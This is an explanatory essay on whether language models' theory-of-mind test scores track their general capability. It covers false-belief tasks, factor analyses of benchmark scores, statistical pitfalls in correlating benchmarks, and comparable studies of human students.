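# Whether Language Models' Theory-of-Mind Scores Track Their General Capability

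## Theory-of-mind scores, general capability scores and how the two are compared

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978 to describe chimpanzees' ability to infer what humans were trying to do, and psychologists soon applied it to children and later to adults. In the 2020s researchers began giving theory-of-mind tests to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

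Most models that score well on theory-of-mind tests also score well on science questions, mathematics and programming. This makes a high theory-of-mind score hard to interpret, because it could reflect a distinct skill with people or whatever the other tests already measure.

The obvious way to compare theory of mind with general capability is to score a set of models on both and correlate the scores. A correlation runs from −1 (one score always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the two always rise together). A correlation of 0.85, for example, would show that theory of mind tracks general capability in that set of models, but it wouldn't explain why. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes two worlds that would produce such a correlation. In the "deep" world, a single underlying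 ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

The essay argues that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in whether anyone could build a model that is brilliant at reading people and poor at reasoning. Such a model is possible only in the contingent world, where nobody has built one because nobody wanted to.

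### What a theory-of-mind test looks like

The classic test is the false-belief task, a story test in which a character's belief about where an object is differs from where it really is. Here is one:

> Nadia puts her book in the desk drawer and goes out to buy milk. While she is away, her brother Owen takes the book out of the drawer, reads a few pages and leaves it on the kitchen shelf. Nadia comes home and wants to read. She goes to get the book from the …

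The right answer is "drawer". The reader knows that the book is on the shelf, but Nadia last saw it going into the drawer and has no reason to think it has moved, so she will look there. To answer correctly, a reader has to keep track of both where the book is and where Nadia thinks it is, then predict her behaviour from what she thinks. A reader who only reports where the book is will answer "shelf".

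A single story proves very little, because a model that always completed the last sentence with the first location in the story would also answer "drawer". So researchers add a true-belief version, in which Nadia stays in the room and watches Owen move the book, and the right answer becomes "shelf". In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen used 12 story templates with 16 versions of each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differed in whether the character knew about the move, which location the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence was about what the character thinks or where the character goes.

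The human participants typed one word to finish the last sentence, and then had to recall where the object had been at the start and at the end. These two memory questions filtered out 513 of 1,156 people, who got at least one wrong. For the models, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each location as the next word. They marked a false-belief passage as correct if the starting location was more probable than the final one, and a true-belief passage as correct if the final location was more probable. The model's score is the share of passages it gets right.

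Newer tests cover a wider range of abilities and formats. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering 8 tasks and 31 abilities, from beliefs and desires to hints, white lies and sarcasm. In one task the model has to choose what a character wants based on a hint she gives. In another it has to judge whether anyone in the story has said something inappropriate. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead of stories. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, the others talk about Linda's new golden retriever, and Kailey comes back. The model, which has read the whole conversation, must say what breed Kailey would think the dog is (she doesn't know) and list everyone who could name the breed. FANToM's strictest score gives credit only if the model correctly answers all six types of question about the same piece of information.

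These are quite different things to ask of a model, and they may not belong under one name. Jones and colleagues note that a person's performance on one theory-of-mind task does not necessarily correlate with their performance on any other. Researchers also dispute whether models pass such tests by reasoning about minds at all. Scores can be correlated without settling that dispute, as long as "the theory-of-mind score" is understood to mean the score on a particular test.

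### Turning a dozen benchmarks into one number

A general capability score is one number summarising a model's results on many knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues developed the standard method in *Safetywashing* (2024) to check their suspicion that many AI "safety" benchmarks were actually measuring general ability. The method works just as well for a theory-of-mind test.

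The analysis used a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. It covered 26 chat models, and a separate analysis covered 27 base models, which have only had the initial training on text. The 12 benchmarks included MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage).

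They then standardised each benchmark's column to mean 0 and variance 1 by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a benchmark on which models range from 5% to 95% would outweigh one on which they range from 60% to 70%.

After that comes principal component analysis. Picture each model as a point in a space with twelve dimensions, one for each benchmark. The models form a cloud, and the cloud is longer in some directions than in others. The first principal component is the direction in which it is longest. In practice this direction is a list of twelve weights, and projecting a model onto it means multiplying each of the model's standardised scores by the matching weight and adding up:

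$$\text{capability score} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{12} z_{12}$$

where the *z*'s are the model's standardised scores and the *w*'s are the weights. If the benchmarks all agree fairly well, the weights come out positive and of similar size, and the result is not very different from a plain average.

Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 4.85, followed by Llama-3 70B at 4.58. Llama-2 7B scored −1.86 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. Zero is the average of the models in the table. These models are now old, and their scores can't be meaningfully compared with a current model's.

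The last step is to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by the test of interest, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If two rankings of five models differ only in that the second and third models have swapped places, the sum of squared differences is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Ranks are safer than raw scores because scores rise more slowly near the top of a benchmark. Going from 90% to 95% can take as much improvement as going from 40% to 70%, but this doesn't affect the ranks.

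Ren and colleagues give two reference points for judging whether a correlation is high. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests that are supposed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 0.815. The capability benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' table correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. So a test that correlates with the capability score at 0.7 or 0.8 is about as closely tied to it as an ordinary capability benchmark would be. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation under 0.4 as low.

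The recipe needs a score for every model on every benchmark, but old models were never run on the new benchmarks, and nobody runs new models on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that benchmarks with only some models in common can still share a scale. Epoch AI publishes a score of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is in current use. For each benchmark, the index fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected result from its index value.

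Any general capability score used in the comparison must exclude the theory-of-mind test, because a test will always correlate with a total that includes it. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the benchmarks that feed into it, and says this is expected.

### The positive manifold and the general factor

All of this works only because models' scores on different benchmarks tend to correlate. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. They found one long ago in human test scores, where people who are good at vocabulary questions also tend to be better than average at puzzles and arithmetic. Language models show the same pattern. Across the benchmarks that Epoch AI compares, the median rank correlation is 0.73, and it is still 0.68 when the two benchmarks come from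 different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined 4,576 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks and found that all 15 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively.

When test scores all correlate with one another, a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, can explain most of the variation they share. The first principal component closely approximates it. In the Ren table, that component accounted for 71% of all the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. In Epoch AI's broader and messier collection, it accounted for about half.

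Researchers have long disagreed about whether the general factor in human test scores is caused by a general ability. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021) describes the two sides. On what it calls the reflective view, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, people have a general ability that makes their scores on different tests correlate. On the formative view, no such ability exists. Each test draws on several mental processes, the processes needed for different tests overlap, and this overlap alone is enough to make all the scores correlate. The general factor is then an informative summary of the scores, like the points total in a decathlon, but not their cause.

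Both views predict a positive manifold, so finding one doesn't show which is right. Much the same problem arises for models in distinguishing Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds, with the further complication that developers choose what to work on.

### Taking general capability out

If two theory-of-mind tests both correlate with general capability across a set of models, they would correlate with each other to some extent even if theory of mind were not a separate ability. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren in the same way, because both increase with age. A correlation of 0.80 between the two tests is therefore not enough on its own to show that theory of mind is a separate ability.

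The partial correlation is the correlation left between two scores after the part each shares with a third score is removed. For tests *x* and *y* and a capability score *g*, the formula is:

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

The product in the numerator is the correlation the two tests would have if only general capability connected them. The denominator rescales the remainder, because there is less variation left to correlate.

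Suppose two theory-of-mind tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.85 with general capability (the numbers are invented). General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 between the tests, which is nearly all of the 0.80. The partial correlation, which controls for general capability, is (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) = 0.0775 / 0.2775, or about 0.28. The tests would also lack what psychologists call discriminant validity, which requires a test to correlate less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the ability it is named for, because each correlates more with general capability than with the other theory-of-mind test.

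The remaining 0.28 may reflect a small but real theory-of-mind ability. One reason for caution is that this result is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If the tests correlated with general capability at 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and at 0.89 it would be 0.04. Nobody knows these inputs to within a few hundredths.

The other reason is noise in the capability score. Suppose there is no separate theory-of-mind ability, and each test correlates at 0.90 with a model's true general ability. The tests then correlate with each other at 0.81. Researchers can't control for true ability, only for a score built from a dozen imperfect benchmarks, which might correlate with it at 0.95. Controlling for that score leaves a partial correlation of 0.29 between the tests, even though general ability is all they have in common. A small positive partial correlation is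 therefore not strong evidence for a separate ability, although one near zero is fairly strong evidence against it.

### How the numbers go wrong

Even a correlation that controls for no other variables can be badly misleading across language models, because testing them is expensive, many of them are closely related, and they improve every few months.

Many comparisons use only ten or fifteen models. If ten models give a correlation of 0.83, the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.96, which covers anything from a loose association to two tests that are practically interchangeable. With fifty models, the interval would be about 0.72 to 0.90, which is narrow enough to be useful. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, complained that there was no standard procedure for testing whether benchmarks agree and that this can lead to invalid conclusions.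 *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) relays advice from Perlitz's group to use at least ten models. It uses fifteen, and puts the standard error at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. Two unrelated tests could therefore easily show a correlation of 0.4 or even 0.5 by chance, so fifteen models can distinguish strong agreement from no agreement but can't show much more.

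The intervals above also assume that the models are independent, which they usually aren't. A model family is a set of models released by one developer under one name, usually sharing data and training methods. Of the 26 chat models in the Ren table, 8 belong to the Qwen1.5 family. From the smallest model to the largest, their capability scores are −7.56, −4.54, −3.44, −2.33, −0.65, 0.93, 0.76 and 2.46, rising at every step but one. Any test on which bigger models do better will put those eight in nearly the same order. They are therefore closer to one piece of evidence that the test tracks capability than to eight, because they show only that this developer's models improve on both as they get larger.

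Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer considerably more often if they share a developer or base architecture. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared several variants fine-tuned from one small Qwen model by which questions each got right. The correlation between variants was 0.90 over all questions pooled together, but fell to 0.46 when they weighted the questions as the overall score does.

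Survey statisticians have a rough way to put a price on this. If *n* observations correlate with each other at ρ on average, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the idea to five language models voting on the same software packages. Their answers correlated at about 0.52, so the five votes were worth about 1.6 independent votes. The formula is meant for averages and doesn't carry over exactly to correlations between benchmarks, but the direction is the same: a study of "26 models" may have the precision of a much smaller one. The remedies are to keep one model per family, or to check whether the correlation also holds within families. Where developers are secretive about what they built on, *PhyloLM* (2024) shows that it is possible to reconstruct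 a family tree of models just from the text they produce, and goes on to test whether closeness on the tree predicts benchmark scores.

Release dates can also produce a correlation. New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate if the sample covers enough years. In an invented example, three yearly batches of models average 30, 60 and 90 points on both a theory-of-mind test and a mathematics test. Within each batch, models scatter around the average by about 5 points on each test, and the two scatters are independent. The correlation over all the models is 0.96, even though knowing that a model is good at mathematics for its year doesn't help predict its theory-of-mind score.

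Epoch AI warns about this in its own data. One of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL of 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 of 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A wide range of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has the same effect as a wide range of release dates. Among the base models in the Ren table, the capability score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with training compute, so in that sample tracking general capability is nearly the same as tracking training compute.

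Researchers can control for release date or compute, or compare only models released in the same year. But if a real general ability improves from year to year, removing the effect of the year also removes most of the differences in ability under study.

Testing only the latest frontier models creates the opposite problem. These models are similarly capable, and a correlation shrinks when capability varies less. If two scores correlate at 0.85 across all models, the expected correlation is only about 0.37 in a group whose capability varies a quarter as much, even though the relation between the two abilities is the same. With only ten models in the group, the confidence interval around 0.37 runs from about −0.34 to 0.81, which is too wide to distinguish a strong correlation from none. Epoch AI gives the example of Fiction.liveBench, which includes only models released since December 2024,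 a period short enough that other benchmarks can rank the models differently.

The correlation can even change sign depending on which models are included. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of long story puzzles in three parts, one of which, Object Placements, is a more complex version of the false-belief task. People move objects while only some of the others are watching, and the model must decide where a given person would look for an object. In one story, a barista is busy with a customer's latte art while the manager moves something from the fridge to the storage room. Sha and Zhao compared the overall MuSR score with the score on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. The correlation was +0.50 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, but −0.64 across the 188 models whose detailed scores were public.

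Model size explains only part of this. After controlling for size, the correlation was +0.32 in the full population and −0.63 in the subset. The subset overrepresents well-known models, and Sha and Zhao suspect that selection or differences in training style explain the rest. Only one of MuSR's three parts concerns beliefs, so the result does not prove that theory of mind and mathematics trade off in those 188 models. It does show that a correlation is of little use without a description of the models behind it.

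### The same question in people

Coyle, Elpers and colleagues (2018), in *General Intelligence (G), Act Scores, And Theory Of Mind*, studied whether theory of mind tracks general ability in college students. They derived a general factor (*g*) from the parts of the ACT and measured theory of mind with two tests. In one, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that fits the expression. In the other, they read short stories and work out what the characters think and feel. The link from *g* to what the two theory-of-mind tests had in common was strong, at 0.65, and once *g* was removed, the remainders of the ACT scores had essentially no relation to theory of mind. They concluded that the connection comes down to "not much more than g". But the two theory-of-mind tests correlated with each other at only 0.27, so they shared about 7% of their variation. *g* therefore accounts for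 a good part of a very small overlap, and its link to each single test was a more modest 0.34 or so. The study was also limited by having only two tests and by its sample, since college students vary less than people in general.

Navarro and colleagues reanalysed an enlarged version of the same dataset, with 278 students who had complete scores, and found a similar link of 0.57. Almost all of it came from the English and Reading parts of the ACT, and dropping Mathematics from the model left the link unchanged. In the raw correlations, Mathematics correlates with the two theory-of-mind tests at 0.20 and 0.24, but these figures fall to −0.01 and 0.02 after partialling out English. English still correlates with both at 0.23 after partialling out Mathematics. They write that the *g* in this dataset is almost entirely verbal. That may reflect the tests as much as the students' minds, since both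 theory-of-mind tests involve words and one is a reading task. The students' two theory-of-mind tests correlate with each other at 0.35, and at 0.28 after removing English, so most of the original correlation survives. In the invented models above, the correlation also fell to 0.28, but from 0.80. The three ACT tests correlate with each other at 0.56 to 0.74, much like the benchmarks in the Ren table, but with the theory-of-mind tests at only 0.20 to 0.33. For people, then, theory-of-mind tests are clearly distinct from academic ones, and the connection between them is mostly through language. A language model takes all of these tests as text, which is one reason to expect a tighter link in models.

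## Factor analyses of language-model abilities and the place of social tasks in them

The main factor analyses of language models show how closely other abilities correlate, but none includes a theory-of-mind test. To find out whether theory of mind belongs with those abilities, researchers could give many models several theory-of-mind tests alongside tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding, and run a factor analysis on all the scores. The closest to direct evidence comes from a study that instead rates individual questions by how much social understanding they require.

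Factor analysis is closely related to the principal component analysis behind the capability score. It is used to find a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would account for the correlations among a set of tests. Each test has a loading on each factor. When there is one factor, the loading is the test's correlation with it, so a test with a loading of 0.9 shares 81% of its variation with the factor, and one with a loading of 0.3 shares 9%.

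### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, made what they believed was the first attempt at a factor analysis of language-model abilities. They used published results from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, for 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They kept 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, dropping those with too many missing scores or no clear cognitive content.

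The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. A standard procedure for choosing the number of factors favoured three, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variation. The comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51, but language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, which is too low to distinguish from zero with 29 models. Larger models scored higher on all three factors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50).

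This suggests that abilities can vary separately in models. GPT-NeoX, for example, had the best language-modelling score of all 29 and below-average scores on the other two factors. But a few unusual models had a lot of influence on the results. Two InstructGPT models, OpenAI's early instruction-followers, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. A factor that mostly separates two models from the other 27 is weak evidence for a distinct reasoning ability in models generally. The smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 on language modelling, which probably explains much of the −0.50. The researchers repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better on small samples and got nearly the same factors, but this adds little support if the same few models strongly influenced both analyses.

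The first author labelled each of the 27 tasks with the main ability it tests, and none of the labels is social. The tasks include school mathematics, law-school admission questions, news summaries and grammar. Those closest to theory of mind are IMDB (deciding whether a film review is positive), CivilComments (deciding whether an online comment is toxic) and NarrativeQA (answering questions about the plots of books and films). Some NarrativeQA questions must be about why a character did something, but nobody scored those questions separately.

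Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

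All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. The four expected abilities did not appear, and the model that assumed them produced impossible negative variances. Ilić and Gignac settled on a general factor, which explained 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.96.

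They give several reasons why the factor might be stronger in models than in people. Models don't get tired or distracted and can take tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, so their scores are very reliable. Reliability is only part of the explanation, because the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63. They also concede that their tests were more alike than those in a full human battery, which would include spatial puzzles. They could have put this more strongly, since nine of the 12 tests are groups of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three sets of specialised-knowledge questions correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Tests this similar will produce a strong general factor almost regardless of what the models are like.

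The sample is also less varied than it looks. It was reduced to 591 models mainly by discarding those whose names were too similar, but two models with very different names can be fine-tuned from the same base model. The results hardly changed with samples of 1,599 or 2,415 models, but those samples contain even more related models, so this doesn't show whether relatedness matters.

Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call their factor intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued elsewhere that language models may show "artificial achievement" instead. Their definition of artificial intelligence requires the task to be novel, but models are trained on much of the internet, which may include many test questions or very similar ones. A high score may therefore not show that a model can solve unfamiliar problems. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac used the neutral name "artificial general ability",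 and in their abstract they left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

The argument is especially strong for the false-belief task. Psychologists have retold the same few stories in thousands of articles and textbooks, so a model's success with one of them could easily be achievement in this sense. Ilić and Gignac's battery can't test this, because it has no false-belief task or any other test of mental states. Its items about people are mostly in HellaSwag and Winogrande. In one HellaSwag item, a woman is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and the model picks the most sensible next sentence. The model needs some idea of what people and dogs usually do, but no one in the story has a false belief.

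### Newer models and harder benchmarks

Both of those studies used models that are now old. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models of late 2025. Developers rarely run old models on new tests, so 58% of the possible scores are missing. The main analysis used only the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first principal component explained 90% of the variation, far more than in the earlier studies.

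Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the following six months, and 64% from September 2024 onwards. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, arrived in the last period. Such a large drop would suggest that models were becoming more specialised.

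But the 64% for the reasoning era rests on only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see how large a first component chance would produce, and with seven models and four benchmarks, chance reaches 64% about one time in twenty. With four models it does so far more often, because four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of roughly 60% on average. The reasoning-era figure is therefore compatible with either a strong common factor or none, and Krakauer says that the second factor that seems to appear in that period is not statistically confirmed.

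The first two of these periods are better evidence for the decline. The five-benchmark analysis gives 92% for the first and 77% for the second, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes the drop to real divergence between models as developers tried different designs and specialisations. That may be right, but seven models is very few, and if the second group were closer together in capability, that alone would have shrunk the correlations.

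Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a set of trade-offs in which models gain at one kind of task at the expense of another, but most of the pattern is an arithmetic result of the subtraction. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's remainders add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones elsewhere. Five such remainders will correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models' abilities. The same analysis of a battery that included a theory-of-mind test could therefore appear to show that social skill trades off against mathematics even if no such trade-off existed.

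The benchmarks Krakauer names are again tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, common sense and instruction-following. One of them, BIG-Bench Hard, has 23 tasks, two of which come close to theory of mind. One involves identifying which of two sentences is sarcastic, and the other includes questions about whether somebody did something intentionally. Krakauer uses only the overall BIG-Bench Hard score, and does not include it in the analyses that give 90% and 64%.

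*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) has the best combination of sample size and recent benchmarks. It analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. The loadings ran from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. The other eight benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, general knowledge, long documents, instruction-following and the use of software tools.

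None of the ten benchmarks tests reasoning about mental states, but in τ²-Bench the model plays a service agent dealing with a simulated customer, who can also take actions. Its loading was 0.82, the second lowest of the ten but still high. An agent that badly misunderstood customers would presumably do poorly on it, so the high loading is a slight hint that practical social skill correlates with the other abilities. However, the agent also has to follow company policy and operate the software correctly, and a single score doesn't show which of these demands was hard.

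In a second analysis, Haznitrama and colleagues used tests from outside the usual set. They thought ordinary benchmarks missed some basic mental abilities, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use with patients and healthy adults. In Raven's matrices, the model works out the pattern in a grid and supplies the missing cell. In a spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. In the Wisconsin card test, it must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. They gave these tests to ten models and compared the results with each model's average on the ten standard benchmarks plus one visual benchmark.

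The overall score on the new tests correlated with the general average at 0.86, but the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with it at only 0.09. Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best single measures of reasoning in people, so the low correlation is surprising. It is probably low because many of the models had trouble reading the images, which has little to do with how well they reason. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only ten models, with a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.68. Even so, nobody could have worked out either correlation from the single factor in the standard benchmarks.

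### Why a theory-of-mind test could still stand apart

The loadings in a factor analysis describe only the tests that went into it. A new test could, mathematically, have zero correlation with every test in the battery, however closely those tests correlate with one another.

Even a study that included a theory-of-mind test could report a dominant general factor when theory of mind was unrelated to it. Suppose the first component explains 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks, and someone adds a theory-of-mind test unrelated to any of them. The component still accounts for the same amount of variation, but across eleven tests instead of ten, so its share falls to 75 × 10/11, or about 68%, which is still higher than the figure Ilić and Gignac reported. The theory-of-mind test's own loading shows how strongly it is related to the factor.

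For example, a factor analysis of the American college students' ACT scores alone would have found a strong general factor, but that factor would have poorly predicted how well those students read faces or characters.

So many different benchmarks correlate in language models that a new one probably will too. This inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how varied the existing benchmarks are, and most of them consist of technical or factual questions with a single correct answer. They are a good basis for predicting how models will do on a new chemistry exam, but a weaker one for predicting theory-of-mind scores, because theory-of-mind tasks resemble them less.

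A single theory-of-mind test would not be enough either, because a factor can appear only if several tests share it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because their battery had four tasks that measure the ability to predict or judge ordinary sentences, while Ilić and Gignac did not find one because they had no such tasks. Burnell and colleagues point out that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks in it. A battery would need at least three or four good tests of theory of mind to show whether it is a separate ability in models, preferably in different formats so that the tests don't correlate merely because they look alike.

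### Measuring social understanding question by question

All these studies compare models with one another, while *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the questions. It defines 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or the amount of work involved, and gives each a scale from 0 to 5. A 0 means the question doesn't make that demand at all, and a 5 means level 5 or above. Each level has a description and three example questions.

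One of the 18 is "mind modelling and social cognition", which is very close to theory of mind. It covers modelling the minds of other agents and working out how the beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions of several agents might combine to produce what they do next. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the classic false-belief story might be rated 4 on this scale and 0 for quantitative reasoning, while a puzzle about which of five groups overlap might be rated 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for social cognition. It is a little odd to place a story that most five-year-olds can manage so near the top, and doing so leaves little room above it for harder things adults do, like guessing what a rival thinks they are planning.

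The researchers built ADeLe by collecting 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and having GPT-4o rate every question on every scale. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average.

To get a model's social level, the researchers look at how often it succeeds at each level of social demand and fit an S-shaped curve:

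$$P(\text{success at level } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-a)}}$$

Here *k* is how steeply success falls as questions get harder, and *a* is the model's ability, the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. In an invented example, a model with a social ability of *a* = 4 and *k* = 1 gets 88% of level-2 questions right, 73% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 27% at level 5. Adding easier questions would raise its percentage correct but leave *a* unchanged. Adding other models to the study would also leave *a* unchanged. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the factor analyses of Burnell and Ilić, where the factors depend on which models are in the sample and researchers have to interpret each factor afterwards.

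They tested 15 models: six from OpenAI, five from the Llama 3 family, and four small Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model (that is, trained on its output). Knowledge depended mostly on size, so large models had high levels and the small distilled ones had low levels. Social ability was associated with reasoning training. On the social scale, models without reasoning training generally levelled off at around 4, while reasoning models kept succeeding at higher levels, and some had an ability above 5. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed this improvement.

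Zhou and colleagues call this surprising, since people think long chains of reasoning help mainly with mathematics and code. They suggest that social questions usually require a model to separate what is true from what someone believes, and that writing out the steps helps with this.

The pattern also shows that similar overall scores can hide different strengths. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters got 69.8% of the whole collection right, and the Llama model with 405 billion got 68.3%, so a single capability scale would place them close together. If they follow the general pattern, though, the smaller model does better on reasoning and social questions, while the larger one does much better on questions that test knowledge.

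The social result warrants caution because only about 300 of the 16,108 questions, fewer than 2%, were usable for the social scale. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the result. They drew the benchmarks mainly from the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences, and most had no social content. This shows how rare social tasks are in ordinary AI testing and makes their absence from the factor analyses less surprising.

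The social questions also test other abilities. For each social level, the researchers kept every question whose other demands were no higher than that level. A level-4 social question can therefore also be a level-4 logic problem, and a model that improves only at logic will get more of these questions right and move up the social scale. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes more generally that a question that is hard in only one way counts the same towards a model's level as one that is equally hard in every way. This alone could explain some of the link between social ability and reasoning training. The reasoning models in the study also differ from the others in their developers, data and base models, so reasoning training is not the only possible cause of the difference in social ability.

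The scale also has a problem at the top. No question in the collection is rated above 5, so a model with an ability of 6 has never been tested at its own level. To make the curve eventually fall, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20, where success is zero, and give it half the total weight. A strong model's exact level therefore depends partly on that choice, and the effect grows with each generation. In the Policy Lab's analysis of 21 models, which includes no Claude models, the best had passed level 5 in every group of abilities, and progress was nearly linear in almost all of them. The results confirm that social ability has been rising along with the other abilities, but they can't show how closely it is linked to them among current models.

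### What could produce a general factor in models

All the factor analyses show a strong general factor in models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. Whether we should expect theory-of-mind scores to load on this factor depends on what produces the factor. There are at least four possible explanations, and Krakauer discusses versions of all of them.

The most obvious confounder is release date, which can make even unrelated abilities correlate. Krakauer tested this by removing the average improvement over time from each benchmark, which left how good each model was for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Release date therefore explains part of the factor, but probably not most of it. The test doesn't correct for differences in size between models released at the same time. Developers often release a large model and a small,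 cheap one in the same month, and the large one is better at everything.

Size can't be the whole explanation either. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so a linear fit explains about 29% of the variance in that factor. Most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters. But the number of parameters is only one part of the scale of a training run, and the amount and quality of the training text are probably just as important.

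Krakauer suggests that language models' abilities could correlate without any common mechanism because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Text that all the models share can't explain why some are better than others, but differences in training could. Some developers collect more text, filter it better or train on it for longer, and a better collection has more of everything in it, from chemistry to novels and advice columns. A model that had learned more from such text would do better at both science and theory of mind, even if it used completely separate machinery for the two.

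Another possibility is that the tests require some of the same skills. A model has to understand the question, follow the instructions and keep track of details before it can show any knowledge of physics or of people. Burnell and colleagues explain the correlations among their three factors this way. In the false-belief story, for example, the model must follow who moved the book and when before it can work out what Nadia believes. If so, a theory-of-mind test should correlate with other tests to the extent that it relies on shared skills, and general capability should not explain all of the variation in its scores.

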